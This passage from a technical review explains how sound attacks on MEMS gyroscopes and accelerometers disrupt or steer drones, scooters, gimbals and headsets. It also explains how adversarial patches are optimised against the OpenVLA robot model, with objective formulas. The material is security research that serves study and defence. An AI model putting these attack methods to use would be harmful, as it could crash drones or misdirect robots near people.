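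### How a fast vibration becomes a slow one

Sampling can slow the false signal further. Tu and colleagues start from a vibration V(t) = A·sin(2πFt + φ), which the converter samples Fs times a second. Reading number i occurs at time i/Fs, so

V[i] = A·sin(2πF·i/Fs + φ).

Now write the frequency as F = n·Fs + ε, where n is the whole number that leaves the smallest remainder ε, somewhere between −Fs/2 and Fs/2. Substituting gives

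V[i] = A·sin(2πn·i + 2πε·i/Fs + φ) = A·sin(2πε·i/Fs + φ).

The term 2πn·i drops out because n·i is a whole number and a sine wave repeats every 2π, so the readings are identical to those from a vibration of frequency ε.

If a converter samples a 20,001 Hz vibration 200 times a second, its output is a 1 Hz oscillation. The vibration completes 100 full cycles and 1/200 of another between readings, so each reading falls slightly later in the cycle than the last. After 200 readings, or one second, the readings have traced out one cycle. A robot rocking back and forth once a second would produce the same readings, so the controller corrects for rocking that isn't happening.

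Tu and colleagues apply the formula directly to the sound's frequency. If a chip first multiplies the incoming signal by its driving signal, the formula applies to the difference between the two frequencies instead. With a driving frequency of 19,570 Hz, the same tone would become 431 Hz, which sampling would turn into 31 Hz. An attacker therefore can't predict the result from the sampling rate alone.

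Aliasing also occurs without an attacker. *TinySense* (2025), a paper on electronics for insect-sized flying robots, describes a gyroscope that was accurate when held in the hand but not in flight. Its developers suspected that the propellers were vibrating faster than the 100 Hz sampling rate could capture, so they turned on a filter inside the chip that removes fast vibrations. Such a filter has to act before sampling, because software that removed the false 1 Hz oscillation afterwards would also remove real rocking at 1 Hz.

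The false signal rarely keeps the constant frequency that the formula gives. When Tu and colleagues played a tone of constant frequency at a motionless iPhone 5S, its gyroscope reported an oscillation whose frequency wandered. They attribute this to small drifts in the sampling rate. If Fs changes by Δ while F stays the same, ε changes by −nΔ. With a 20,000 Hz vibration and 200 samples a second, n is 100, so a 0.01 Hz drift in the sampling rate shifts the output frequency by 1 Hz. A drift in the driving frequency would also shift the output frequency, and Jeong and colleagues note that temperature and age can cause such a drift.

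### Fifteen gyroscopes and a loudspeaker

Engineers had known for years that loud noise degrades MEMS gyroscopes. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (USENIX Security 2015), Son, Shin and colleagues asked whether an attacker could use such noise to bring down a drone.

Researchers bought 15 gyroscope models from four manufacturers. In an echo-free chamber, they fixed each chip to a frame and placed an ordinary loudspeaker 10 centimetres above it. The speaker played single tones from 100 Hz to 30,000 Hz in steps of 100 Hz, roughly as loud as a hairdryer, while a computer collected 1,000 readings for each tone. They tested 12 chips of each of three models and two of each of the others.

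Seven models resonated. One did so at around 8,000 Hz, a high but clearly audible pitch, and two near 20,000 Hz, at the edge of hearing. The other four responded only to ultrasound, between about 26,000 and 29,000 Hz.

A motionless gyroscope should give nearly constant readings, so Son and colleagues measured how much the readings scattered (their standard deviation) with and without the sound. The table gives the ratio of the two, averaged over the chips of each model. A ratio of 1 means the sound had no effect. A drone tips about the X and Y axes (pitch and roll) and turns about the vertical Z axis (yaw).

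| Gyroscope | Manufacturer | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L3G4200D (used in drone A) | STMicroelectronics | 3.8 | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| L3GD20 | STMicroelectronics | 21.2 | 31.0 | 1.4 |
| LSM330 | STMicroelectronics | 13.6 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| MPU6000 (used in drone B) | InvenSense | 1.1 | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| MPU6050 | InvenSense | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| MPU6500 | InvenSense | 21.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| MPU9150 | InvenSense | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

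The abstract by Son and colleagues puts the increase at "dozens of times", but only two of the seven models reached a ratio of 20 on any axis. The gyroscope in the drone that the attack brought down had far smaller ratios. The text also says that sound affected the InvenSense chips only on the Z axis, but the figures for the MPU6500 contradict this.

The other eight models may still be vulnerable. The datasheets for five of them list resonant frequencies that Son and colleagues did not find in their scan, even when they halved the steps to 50 Hz. Some of those frequencies lay above the scan's 30,000 Hz limit. A narrow resonance can also fall between two tones, and the speaker may have been too quiet to excite others.

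### From the false rotation to the rotors

Son and colleagues then built two drones, because most finished drones don't let the buyer choose the gyroscope. They attached a small Bluetooth speaker to each, again 10 centimetres above the gyroscope, and flew each drone with the sound off for ten seconds, on for ten, then off for ten.

Drone A had climbed to just over a metre when the sound started. It dropped at once and could not climb again, although the pilot kept the throttle set for a slow climb. When the sound stopped, it rose normally. Son and colleagues repeated the attack 20 times, and it lost control and crashed every time.

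The false signal reached its rotors through a PID controller, a common type of feedback control that adds up three terms. For each axis, drone A's software calculated

correction = P + I − D.

To calculate P, the software multiplies the gyroscope's reading by a fixed gain and subtracts the result from the rotation the pilot requested. I accumulates past errors, but its gain in drone A was so small that it had little effect. D responds to change. The software takes the difference between the latest reading and the one three readings earlier, and multiplies it by another gain.

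When the drone is level and the pilot asks for no rotation, all three terms should be close to zero. If sound makes the gyroscope report a fast rotation to the right, P produces a strong correction to the left. Moments later the false rate swings to the left and P reverses. D can make this worse because it depends on the change between readings, and a reading near one peak differs from a reading near the opposite peak by twice the size of either.

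The software adds these corrections to the throttle setting to get each rotor's command, which it limits to between 1,150 and 1,850 units. During the attack, the commands swung between these limits. Corrections that large outweighed the pilot's throttle, so holding it steady didn't help. The false rotation averages out over each cycle, but this controller reacts to every reading, so the drone lost its balance before the errors could cancel. Son and colleagues found no step in the software that checked or filtered the gyroscope's readings.

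### Why the other drone stayed up

The same attack had no effect on drone B. Its flight software used essentially the same control method with slightly different gains, but its gyroscope resonated only on the Z axis. Son and colleagues note that drone B also had a magnetometer, an electronic compass that senses heading independently of the gyroscope.

The axis probably helped too. An error in yaw turns a drone on the spot while it stays level, whereas an error in pitch or roll tips it over, so that its rotors push it sideways instead of holding it up. Drones also correct their heading slowly. Jeong and colleagues modelled a different drone and found that it responded to oscillations up to about 4 Hz in roll and 5 Hz in pitch, but only up to 0.005 Hz in yaw, or one cycle every 200 seconds.

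The two drones differed in frame, software and gyroscope, so the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that a vulnerable gyroscope alone is not enough to bring a drone down.

### How close the speaker had to be

In all 20 crashes, the speaker was attached to the drone. Son and colleagues did not attack from a distance because a speaker on a long arm would have unbalanced the drone, and a speaker on the ground would have been hard to aim at a flying target. Instead, they estimated the attack's range by calculation.

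The researchers replayed the recorded gyroscope signal through the control software at different strengths. At 37% of its original strength, the signal still swung every rotor command across the full range. In flight tests, the quietest sound that would crash the drone was at about 30% of the speaker's maximum amplitude, measured at 108.5 decibels. In open air, sound loses 20·log₁₀(d/d₀) decibels between a distance d₀ from the source and a larger distance d. The small speaker, which produces 113 decibels at 10 centimetres, could therefore crash the drone from up to about 17 centimetres away. A military-style loudspeaker that produces 140 decibels at 1 metre could do so from up to 37.58 metres.

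The second figure is more precise than the evidence allows. Nobody tested it, and the formula leaves out sound absorbed by the air, rotor noise and any casing around the chip. The paper's loudness figures are also inconsistent. Its table of flight results lists 97 decibels at drone A's resonant frequency, which is below the level supposedly needed for a crash. A casing may protect a chip less than Son and colleagues assumed. They expected the iPhone 5S to withstand their attack because of its compact body, but Tu and colleagues later disturbed the same phone, though with a much higher tone than the one that brought down drone A.

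### Whether resonance alone causes a crash

Jeong and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2015 study, later questioned its explanation. They simulated a hovering drone running PX4, a widely used flight program, and added false oscillations of up to about 230 degrees per second to its gyroscope readings. In most of the software-only simulations, the drone shook slightly but stayed in the air.

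PX4 passes gyroscope readings through a digital filter that removes most oscillations above 30 Hz. Even with the filter off, only false oscillations below about 5 Hz caused a crash. But the drone crashed every time when the same flight software ran on a real control board connected to the simulator.

The difference was in the timing. The simulated sensor delivered a reading exactly every 4 milliseconds, whereas the real board's readings came slightly early or late, with a standard deviation of 457 microseconds. This irregularity, called sampling jitter, arises from imprecise clocks and from processors switching between tasks. It does little harm in normal flight because a drone turns only slightly in that time, but a fast oscillation changes much more. If a false signal swings at 100 Hz with a peak of 230 degrees per second, taking a reading 80 microseconds late can alter it by more than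 11 degrees per second. Jitter therefore spreads the signal over many frequencies, including low ones that pass through the filter and move the drone.

In the simulations, false gyroscope signals began to cause crashes at about 80 microseconds of jitter. A real 3DR Solo drone had 103 microseconds. It crashed when Jeong and colleagues fed false readings into its firmware, but kept hovering when they generated the readings as if there were no jitter. They used no sound in these flights. In a separate test with a loudspeaker and a control board on the ground, the false signal spread across the low frequencies as predicted, and the part left after filtering was stronger than the genuine signal.

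This means that a gyroscope's resonance is a poor predictor of a crash without details of the software and electronics around it. The 2015 result still stands, since drone A did fall when the sound came on. Its software, unlike PX4, apparently had no filter that the false signal had to get past, and nobody measured its timing.

### Gyroscopes in use since 2015

The 2015 study showed that an ordinary speaker could disturb several popular gyroscopes and that one drone design had no protection against this. Seven of the 15 models tested resonated, but the sample consisted of models that were easy to buy online, so it can't be used to reliably estimate the share of all gyroscopes that resonated then or do now.

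Later measurements suggest that manufacturers have not eliminated the problem. Jeong and colleagues tested six InvenSense models, including the two on their PX4 control board, and all six resonated between 27,100 and 27,600 Hz. While motionless, they reported false rotations with peaks of 23 to 144 degrees per second. The false signals oscillated at frequencies from 0.9 to 206 Hz, so some were slow enough for a drone to follow without jitter.

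The most recent measurements are from *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026), which studied the gimbals of two current commercial drones. A gimbal is a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to keep a camera steady. Both gimbals moved when vibrated at certain frequencies between 5,000 and 30,000 Hz. In the one examined in detail, the movement was almost exactly proportional to the strength of the vibration, as the oscillator model predicts, and was about ten times stronger in yaw than in pitch or roll. Li and colleagues produced the vibration with a transducer attached to the gimbal's housing, so they showed that the gyroscopes inside still resonate but did not measure how loud a sound in the air would have to be to have the same effect.

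*Siren Song* (2025) reports that sound attacks also succeeded against the accelerometers in virtual- and mixed-reality headsets. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) still lists sound among the known attacks on motion sensors.

For many chips now on sale, the only available information comes from manufacturers' statements. In *MEMs Resonance from Acoustic Injection*, an undated thread on Bosch Sensortec's forum, a respondent wrote that only one of the company's products, the BMI088, has mechanical damping against vibration and might resist such attacks, but gave no test results. The product page for TDK InvenSense's *ICM-42688-P*, the gyroscope in the insect-sized robots, lists robotics as a target market, but there appears to be no published acoustic test of that chip.

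## Can sound steer a machine, or only disrupt it?

Sound can steer some machines, but the control is usually crude, and the attacker nearly always has to watch the target and keep adjusting the sound. The best results came from machines that were standing still or had a vibrating device attached. In the one study that tried to control moving drones with a distant speaker, the drones crashed.

### A toy car and a government alert

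The drone crashes of 2015 showed that sound could make a gyroscope's readings useless. In *WALNUT*, Trippel and colleagues (2017) tried to use sound to control the readings of accelerometers, which measure acceleration through the movement of a tiny mass on springs. In one demonstration, they drove a toy car by playing a music file through the speaker of the phone that served as its remote control. A person normally drives the car by tilting the phone, so false readings from the phone's accelerometer acted as commands. In March 2017, ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, issued an alert about design flaws in MEMS accelerometers.

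One of the two methods in *WALNUT* exploits the sensor's amplifier. A loud enough tone overloads the amplifier, which then cuts off the peaks of the signal. If it cuts off more on one side than the other, the signal's average is no longer zero, and a filter that smooths out the vibration leaves a constant error. Tu and colleagues point out that this works only on sensors with a vulnerable amplifier, and that the amplifier determines the direction of the error. The toy car's phone received false readings in only one direction.

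The other method uses aliasing. If the sound's frequency is an exact multiple of the sampling rate, the sensor always samples the vibration at the same point in its cycle. The output is then a constant, A·sin φ, where A is the strength of the vibration and φ is that point in the cycle. An attacker who can adjust the sound's loudness and timing can set this constant to a chosen value, positive or negative. But Trippel and colleagues did this on bare sensors wired to a circuit board, where they could see the readings and access the sampling process. An attacker usually can't do either when the sensor is inside a finished product.

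### Why a steady reading does not stay steady

The false reading stays steady only if the sound's frequency is almost exactly a multiple of the sampling rate. In the earlier example of a 20,000 Hz vibration sampled 200 times a second, a drift of 0.01 Hz in the sampling rate turns the steady reading into a 1 Hz oscillation. If the false rotation starts at its peak, it falls to zero within a quarter of a second and then reverses. To keep it from reversing for ten seconds, the sampling rate would have to stay constant to about one part in a million.

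Real devices are much less stable. Tu and colleagues tracked one phone's gyroscope for three hours and found that the sound frequency needed for a steady reading varied over a 10 Hz range. It tended to fall as the phone ran, possibly because the phone warmed up, but usually changed by less than 1 Hz over a minute or two. In *KITE* (2022), Gao, Zhang and colleagues recorded the sampling rates of seven volunteers' phones for two weeks. The rates were nominally 50 Hz but varied over a range of about 0.3 Hz. At 50 Hz, a 0.01 Hz drift in the sampling rate shifts the false signal from a 20,000 Hz vibration by 4 Hz.

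A plain tone will therefore produce an oscillation, and to steer a machine the attacker has to stop its two halves from cancelling.

### Making an oscillation push one way

Tu and colleagues found two ways to do this. In the first, which they call a Side-Swing attack, the attacker turns the sound up while the false rotation points in the wanted direction and down while it points the other way. If the peak false rate is A_h during the loud half of the cycle and A_l during the quiet half, the average over a cycle is

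(A_h − A_l)/π.

With the sound off for half of each cycle, the gyroscope's average false reading is about 32% of its peak. The estimated angle grows while the sound is on and stays the same while it is off.

The Switching attack changes the sound's frequency instead of its loudness. It alternates between two tones, one slightly above a multiple of the sampling rate and one slightly below. With the higher tone, the sensor samples the vibration a little later in its cycle each time. With the lower tone, it samples a little earlier each time, so the false signal runs backwards. The attacker switches tones as the false rotation falls from its peak towards zero, which makes it climb back to the peak instead of changing direction. This doubles the average to 2A/π, or about 64% of the peak, because both halves of the cycle now indicate rotation in the same direction.

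Both methods worked on phones lying still. Under a Side-Swing attack, an iPhone 5 registered a turn of 1,008 degrees, nearly three full rotations, in about 25 seconds. The false rotation rate averaged only 15% of its peak, less than half the theoretical value, perhaps because a person was adjusting the loudness by hand. Under a Switching attack, an iPhone 7 registered 372 degrees in the same time. It was much less sensitive to the sound, but its false rotation rate averaged 58% of the peak.

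The attacker has to know the direction of the false rotation at each moment. Tu and colleagues could not read the sensors inside most products, so they watched how the machines responded. For example, when a scooter's motor begins to slow, the false rotation is weakening and the attacker needs to change the tone. Finding a suitable frequency this way took 10 to 60 seconds, and the researchers had to correct for drift after several minutes. The false signal also had to oscillate less than about once a second for a person to keep up.

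A computer can do better if it has access to the gyroscope's readings. Tu and colleagues wrote a phone app that read the gyroscope, without needing the user's permission, and played the sound through the phone's speaker. It turned the heading in Google Maps by about 390 degrees in 32 seconds, then about as far in the opposite direction. But this attacker already has software running on the target, which is more access than a physical-input attack normally assumes.

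### Seventeen devices, but only one robot

Sound affected 23 of the 25 devices, and Tu and colleagues could influence 17 of them in a chosen direction. Ten of those 17 were not moving machines: six phones, two computer mice that the user moves through the air, and two pieces of virtual-reality equipment. On these ten, the attack moved a cursor, a picture or an angle on a screen.

The other seven had motors: two balancing scooters, a one-wheeled transporter, two camera stabilisers, an electric screwdriver and one robot. The robot, a small self-balancing model called Mitu, sped up in the direction of the false rotation. It also responded from 7.8 metres, the greatest distance of any device. By the researchers' rule of thumb, a Side-Swing attack could control it from about 4 metres. The scooters responded from at most 3 metres, so by the same rule the attack could control them from about 1.5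 metres. The one-wheeled transporter only tilted slightly. The sound did not affect the gyroscope in a second balancing robot, the MiP, but disturbing its accelerometer made the robot stop and fall over.

In the camera stabilisers, the accelerometer limits how far an attacker can tilt the camera. A stabiliser turns against any rotation it measures, so a false rotation in one direction makes the camera turn in the other. As the camera tilts, the stabiliser uses the accelerometer's measurement of gravity to correct its estimated angle. This correction grows with the error until it balances the false rotation and the camera stops tilting. Gravity provides no such correction for turns about the vertical axis.

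Tu and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to follow a moving target while tuning the sound by hand, and that a scooter rider's movements could counteract the attack. Their results support the claim that sound can control the direction and rough speed of a nearby, nearly stationary machine with one important axis of rotation, but a drone moves and rotates around three axes.

### Several axes and moving targets

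Gao and colleagues tried to remove both restrictions. They began by looking for a way to produce a steady false rotation despite drift. A false signal that would otherwise vary as cos(2πεt + φ), where ε is the frequency left after sampling, becomes constant if the sound's strength varies as the reciprocal:

Γ/cos(2πεt + φ) × cos(2πεt + φ) = Γ.

Here Γ is the reading the attacker wants. No speaker can follow this formula exactly, because the required loudness becomes infinite whenever the cosine reaches zero. The attacker avoids those moments by jumping to a different point in the sound's cycle. The attacker also needs an up-to-date value of ε, obtained by observing the target with a camera or an attached motion sensor.

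Gao and colleagues used a speaker 2 metres away to make a bare gyroscope report false rotation. When they aimed for 2 degrees per second, the readings averaged 2.03, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Real rotation at that speed gave a standard deviation of 0.07, so a controller would have trouble telling the two apart from the readings alone. They also varied the false rate over time to make the readings trace the letters "KITE".

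A sound usually disturbs more than one of a sensor's axes, so an attempt to turn a drone may also tip it over. Gao and colleagues found that the false acceleration lies along the line from the speaker to the sensor, while the false rotation lies at right angles to that line. They placed three speakers in different directions and adjusted the strength of each so that the unwanted parts cancelled. In one phone, they concentrated up to 99% of the false signal's energy on the chosen axis. On a stationary drone, the axis of the false rotation was within 9 degrees of the intended one when the speakers were at right angles to one another, and within 15 degrees when they were not.

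A moving target causes a different problem. Sound at 20,000 Hz has a wavelength of about 1.7 centimetres in air, so moving 9 millimetres towards or away from the speaker shifts the vibration by half a cycle and reverses the false rotation. To correct for this, the attacker must know the distance to within a few millimetres. Gao and colleagues used a camera and software accurate to about 2 millimetres, but the software took two seconds to produce each result. That is good enough for a target moving slowly or at a nearly constant speed.

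The method did work on simple motion. Gao and colleagues injected a false rotation equal and opposite to that of a sensor turning on a table at up to 4 degrees per second, and the sensor measured almost no movement. They also injected a false rotation of 2 degrees per second into a Mitu robot moving at up to 0.2 metres per second, no more than 3 metres away.

Carefully shaped sound did not steer drones in flight. The attackers could not predict the drones' movements well enough to line up the sound, and the drones crashed. On one of them, a DJI Spark, the readings had a standard deviation of 1.31 degrees per second under the shaped sound and about 1.45 under a plain tone, so shaping the sound hardly improved on the disruption that a plain tone causes.

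To control a moving drone, Gao and colleagues attached a small device to its shell, which kept the distance to the drone's sensor constant. The device sent vibrations through the drone's body instead of the air and measured the drone's actual motion with its own motion sensor. The standard deviation of the readings fell to 0.08 degrees per second.

The researchers tested the device on a drone flying about 200 metres above the ground. The drone was supposed to fly east and then turn north. When it began to turn, the device made the gyroscope register that it was already turning at 5 degrees per second, so the drone kept flying about 11 degrees off its original heading. Later, a false anticlockwise rotation made the drone compensate by turning clockwise, and it headed south. In a second flight, the device injected a false forward acceleration of 0.4 metres per second squared, and the drone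 braked and stopped after about 10 seconds.

These flights are the strongest evidence that false vibrations can change a drone's route, but they depended on a device fixed to the drone beforehand and on the researchers disabling GPS. GPS would have independently shown that the drone was off course. Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker could also jam or falsify GPS, but they did not combine the two attacks. They show only one flight path for each attack, so the reliability is unknown.

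In the paper, a 30-watt speaker controlled the gyroscope readings of a phone 10.3 metres away, and a 50-watt one reached more than 13 metres. The phone was stationary, so these distances give little indication of the range at which anyone could steer a robot.

### Making a drone follow the wrong person

An attacker may not need to control a drone's flight if the drone is following somebody. Li and colleagues designed their Banshee attack for drones that keep a moving person or vehicle in view with a gimbal-mounted camera. False rotation readings from the gyroscope cause the gimbal to turn the camera, and the tracking software then mistakes somebody else for its target.

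Tracking software searches for its target near where the target last appeared, or where its recent motion would put it. A sudden turn of the camera shifts everything in the picture. If this moves another person into the search area, the software may follow that person from then on. The attacker therefore needs a decoy close to the target, typically 1 to 3 metres away, and lined up so that turning the camera moves the decoy into the search area.

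Before the attack, Li and colleagues measured how an identical gimbal responds to sound. They could not see the drone's video, so during the attack they ran an imitation of its tracking software on their own computer. External sensors gave them the positions of the drone, the target and the decoy. Four times a second, the computer calculated the camera movement most likely to cause a mistake and adjusted the sound to produce it. Whenever the gimbal started to turn the wrong way, the system shifted the sound by half a cycle to reverse the false rotation. This is the same principle as the Switching attack, but with a computer monitoring the movement.

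The headline success rates, 93.6% in simulation and 95.5% in physical tests, include trials in which the software lost its target without switching to the decoy. The table lists the two outcomes separately. The bench figures are averages over five tracking programs.

| Test | Switched to the decoy | Switched or lost the target |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two gimbals | 75.0% | 93.6% |
| Drone on a bench, vibrating device attached | 78% | 98% |
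| Drone on a bench, speaker in the air | 84% | 96% |
| Drone hovering, vibrating device attached | 60% | 80% |

Counting lost targets makes the attack look more reliable than it is. In simulation, strong gusts of wind alone made SORT, one of the programs, lose its target in 75% of trials. Switching is better evidence of control because it was uncommon without an attack, with rates of at most 11% for any program in calm conditions and 18% in wind.

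Better recognition of the target's appearance did not help. A more advanced program, designed to ignore similar-looking distractors, switched to the wrong person in more than 92% of the simulated attacks, compared with fewer than 60% for SORT, which relies on motion and more often lost track of everyone. Raising the camera's frame rate from 30 to 60 images a second reduced the attack's success rate, because the picture shifts less between images.

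The hovering test is the most realistic because it used the drone's built-in tracking software, which the attackers knew nothing about. The drone selected the decoy in six of ten trials at a height of about 5 metres. It stayed in place, so the test did not show whether it would follow the wrong person. In the speaker tests, the speaker did not touch the drone but was about 10 centimetres below the gimbal. Li and colleagues suggest that specialised equipment might extend the range beyond 100 metres, but they did not test this.

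### When a camera contradicts the false motion

A robot that also has a camera could, in principle, detect false gyroscope or accelerometer readings by comparing them with the motion in the camera's images. Many systems combine the two kinds of data to work out where they are, a process called visual-inertial SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). Virtual and mixed reality headsets do this too, and *Siren Song* examined what happens when sound corrupts the motion sensors but not the camera.

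The researchers first added false accelerations to recorded data and ran the data through ORB-SLAM3, a widely used open-source program. In a recording of somebody walking about 4 metres, a constant sideways error of 2.1 metres per second squared put the final position off by 1.1 metres. The accelerometer alone would have been off by more than 100 metres after ten seconds, so the camera corrected most of the error. At 4.1 metres per second squared, the final position was off by 1.8 metres. Above about 6 metres per second squared, the program could no longer reconcile the camera and accelerometer data, lost track of its position and reset it to the starting point.

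Another program, OpenVINS, does not reset in this way. A small false acceleration shifted its estimated path, but a larger one made the estimated position drift without limit. With short, more realistic disturbances, the error sometimes appeared only long after the disturbance ended, and then grew exponentially. The same false reading can therefore produce a wrong position, a reset or a runaway error, depending on how the software handles conflicting sensor readings.

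The reset also occurred on a real headset, Microsoft's HoloLens 2. The researchers put it on a remote-controlled car, which drove forward for ten seconds while a speaker 5 to 10 centimetres from the headset played an audible tone. After the car and the tone stopped, the headset's estimated position jumped back to the starting point in more than 90% of trials. The tone did not cause this jump when the headset was stationary, perhaps because the software could treat the disturbance as noise. The attack failed below about half the speaker's maximum volume. Sound had no clear effect on a second headset, the Meta Quest 3, in the sensor tests.

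This attacker needed no live feedback but had little control over the result. The reset always returned the headset to the same point, and the researchers state that they did not achieve full control. Even in simulation, the position error did not always follow the direction of the false reading. For example, a false forward acceleration could produce an error in height. A robot using similar software might plan its next movement from the wrong position, but an attacker would struggle to choose that position.

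### How much control each attack gave

The table lists the most control each study demonstrated over a device, along with the conditions.

| Study | Most control shown | Position of the sound source | Live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WALNUT* | Drove a toy car through its phone, with errors in one direction | The phone's own speaker | Readings visible in the tests on bare sensors |
| Tu and colleagues | Chose the direction and rough speed of motors on nearly stationary machines | Up to about 4 metres, estimated | Needed, usually by watching the machine |
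| Gao and colleagues, remote | Set false readings on stationary or slow targets; crashed moving drones | 2 to 3 metres for robots and bare sensors | Needed, from a camera |
| Gao and colleagues, attached | Changed a drone's route with GPS off | On the drone | Needed, from an attached sensor |
| Li and colleagues | Made a hovering drone select the wrong person | On the gimbal | Needed, from an attached sensor or a camera |
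| *Siren Song* | Reset a moving headset's position | 5 to 10 centimetres | Not needed |

In these experiments, every attack that could steer a finished product in either direction at will relied on a person or program to measure the effect and correct the sound. An attacker without this feedback can still disrupt a machine by making it fall, stop or lose its position.

None of the machines named in these papers walks, although Gao and colleagues name only 17 of their 28 devices in the paper itself. Legged and humanoid robots also use gyroscopes to balance, and a false tilt reading could make one fall. But they have sensors in their joints, and sometimes in their feet, that two-wheeled robots lack, so the results for scooters and small balancing robots do not show how easily sound could steer legged or humanoid robots.

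## How does a printed patch change the actions of a vision-language-action model?

A printed patch causes errors in a robot's neural network, not in its camera. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first such attacks on VLA models, against OpenVLA, a model that anyone can download. In simulation, patches covering about 5% of the image made the robot fail almost every task. On a real arm, the attack succeeded in about 43% of trials.

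### From an image to seven bins

Each action that OpenVLA outputs consists of seven numbers, one for each DoF:

A = [ΔPₓ, ΔP_y, ΔP_z, ΔRₓ, ΔR_y, ΔR_z, gripper].

The first three numbers in each action move the gripper along three axes, the next three rotate it about those axes, and the last opens or closes it. On a high-end consumer graphics card, the model produces about six actions a second.

Most of OpenVLA is a language model, Llama 2, which writes text by repeatedly choosing a token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. The developers made it output movements by representing them as tokens, as *OpenVLA* (2024) describes. For each DoF, they took the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training movements, which leaves out rare extremes, and divided it into 256 bins of equal width. They then replaced the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary with tokens for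 the bins. The model gives every bin a probability, and the most probable bin becomes the command for that DoF.

This is the simplest way to encode actions, according to *Physical AI* (2026). RT-1 and RT-2, two earlier Google models, also use 256 bins, while some other models output continuous values.

### Why the next bin hardly matters

Suppose one action can move the gripper up to 2 centimetres backwards or forwards along an axis. Each of the 256 bins then covers 40 ÷ 256 millimetres, or about 0.16 millimetres. If a patch shifts the prediction into the next bin, the gripper ends up about 0.16 millimetres off target. Even if the model made this error six times a second in the same direction, the gripper would drift by only about a millimetre per second, and the model could correct the drift as new images came in.

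Somewhat larger errors may not matter either. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) retrained OpenVLA on more varied instructions and measured how often the model's predictions fell within five bins of the correct one. The paper describes that range as physically plausible. In the example above, five bins are 0.8 millimetres.

An attack on an ordinary image classifier succeeds if the network chooses any wrong label. For each degree of freedom of a robot arm, the vision-language-action model chooses one of 256 bins, and some of the 255 wrong bins produce almost the right movement. An attack that only makes the correct bin less likely may therefore shift the model to a neighbouring bin and barely change the movement. Wang and colleagues designed their attacks around the movement that each bin produces.

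### What the patch aims for

To make a patch, the attacker needs a formula, called an objective, that scores how well the patch works. Wang and colleagues wrote three objectives, and in each a lower score is better for the attacker. In the formulas, x is a camera image, δ is the patch, x + δ is the image with the patch in it, y is the correct action, and E is the average over many images.

The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) pushes each command towards the limit that is furthest from the correct value. For DoF number i, the largest possible error is

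dᵢ,max = max(|yᵢ − y_min|, |yᵢ − y_max|).

If the correct bin is 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, the largest possible error is 155 bins, because the farther end of the scale is 255. The attacker tries to make the actual error as large a fraction of those 155 bins as possible.

There is a mathematical obstacle. The command depends on which bin has the highest probability, and a tiny change to the patch usually leaves that bin the same, so the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. UADA instead uses the average of all the bin numbers, weighted by their probabilities, which shifts slightly with every change. If pⱼ is the probability of bin j and c is the correct bin, the error becomes

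dᵢ′ = |Σⱼ j·pⱼ − c|,

and the objective is

L(UADA) = E[Σᵢ dᵢ′(x + δ, y) / dᵢ,max(y)]⁻¹.

The −1 inverts the sum, so a larger error gives a lower score.

This average can mislead the attacker. Suppose the correct bin is 128, and a patch leaves it with a probability of 0.6 while raising bin 255 to 0.4. The weighted average moves by about 51 bins, which looks like progress, but bin 128 is still the most probable, so the robot moves correctly.

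The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) deals only with the first three DoFs, which together form an arrow showing where the gripper should go. It tries to turn that arrow away from the intended direction:

L(UPA) = E[α·cos(y_adv, y) + β / ‖y_adv − y‖].

y_adv is the movement the model outputs with the patch in view. The cosine is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The second term shrinks as the distance between the tips of the arrows grows. The weights α and β set how much each term counts, and Wang and colleagues chose 0.8 and 0.2.

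If the correct movement is one unit forwards and the patch slows it to 0.9 units, the score is 0.8 + 0.2/0.1 = 2.8. A movement of one unit to the side scores about 0.14, and one unit backwards scores −0.7. Once the error is fairly large, the second term can fall only slightly further, so the objective rewards a wrong direction much more than a large movement.

The Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA) makes the model output a value that the attacker has chosen. Its objective is

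L(TMA) = E[H(F(x + δ), y_T)],

where F is the model's output, y_T is the chosen value and H is the cross-entropy, which for a single DoF is −log p, with p the probability of the chosen bin. The score is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.1 when it is 90%. OpenVLA's developers trained the model with the same kind of formula. They used it to make the demonstrated movement more likely, and the attacker uses it to make a different movement more likely.

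### One patch for many images

All three objectives assume white-box access. The attacker starts with a square of random colours, pastes it into an image, runs the model and computes the score. The attacker then works backwards through the network to find how a small change to each pixel of the patch would alter the score, and adjusts the pixels accordingly. Wang and colleagues repeated this many thousands of times, each time keeping the colours within the normal range for an image.

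A patch made for a single image would probably fail a moment later, because the arm moves after every action and the next image is different. The attacker also may not know which task the robot will be doing. Each formula therefore contains an average. Wang and colleagues drew images from large collections of recorded robot tasks and kept changing them, so that the patch's effect would not depend on the details of any one scene. They also adjusted the patch slightly many times for each new set of images. More adjustments made the attack stronger and steadier, but with diminishing returns.

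A printed patch also changes shape in the image when the camera sees it from an angle. Before each adjustment, the researchers therefore distorted the patch at random with

T = [1, sh_y; sh_x, 1] · [cos θ, −sin θ; sin θ, cos θ],

where the semicolons separate the rows of each matrix. The right-hand matrix rotates the patch by an angle θ, and the left-hand one slants it sideways and upwards by sh_x and sh_y. A patch that works under many such distortions is more likely to work when it lies crookedly on a table. The formula does not cover changes in lighting, blur or the colours a printer can reproduce.

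Some of the patches look a lot like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that OpenVLA's training data showed only a few kinds of robot from a few camera positions, so the model came to rely on what those robots look like. This is plausible because OpenVLA receives no readings from the arm's joints and has to estimate the gripper's position from the image. A shape that resembles a joint might make that estimate wrong.

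### How far the commands moved

Wang and colleagues measured the size of the errors with the normalised action discrepancy, or NAD. For each DoF under attack, they divided the actual error by the largest possible error, and then took the average:

NAD = (1/I) Σᵢ |F(x)ᵢ − yᵢ| / dᵢ,max,

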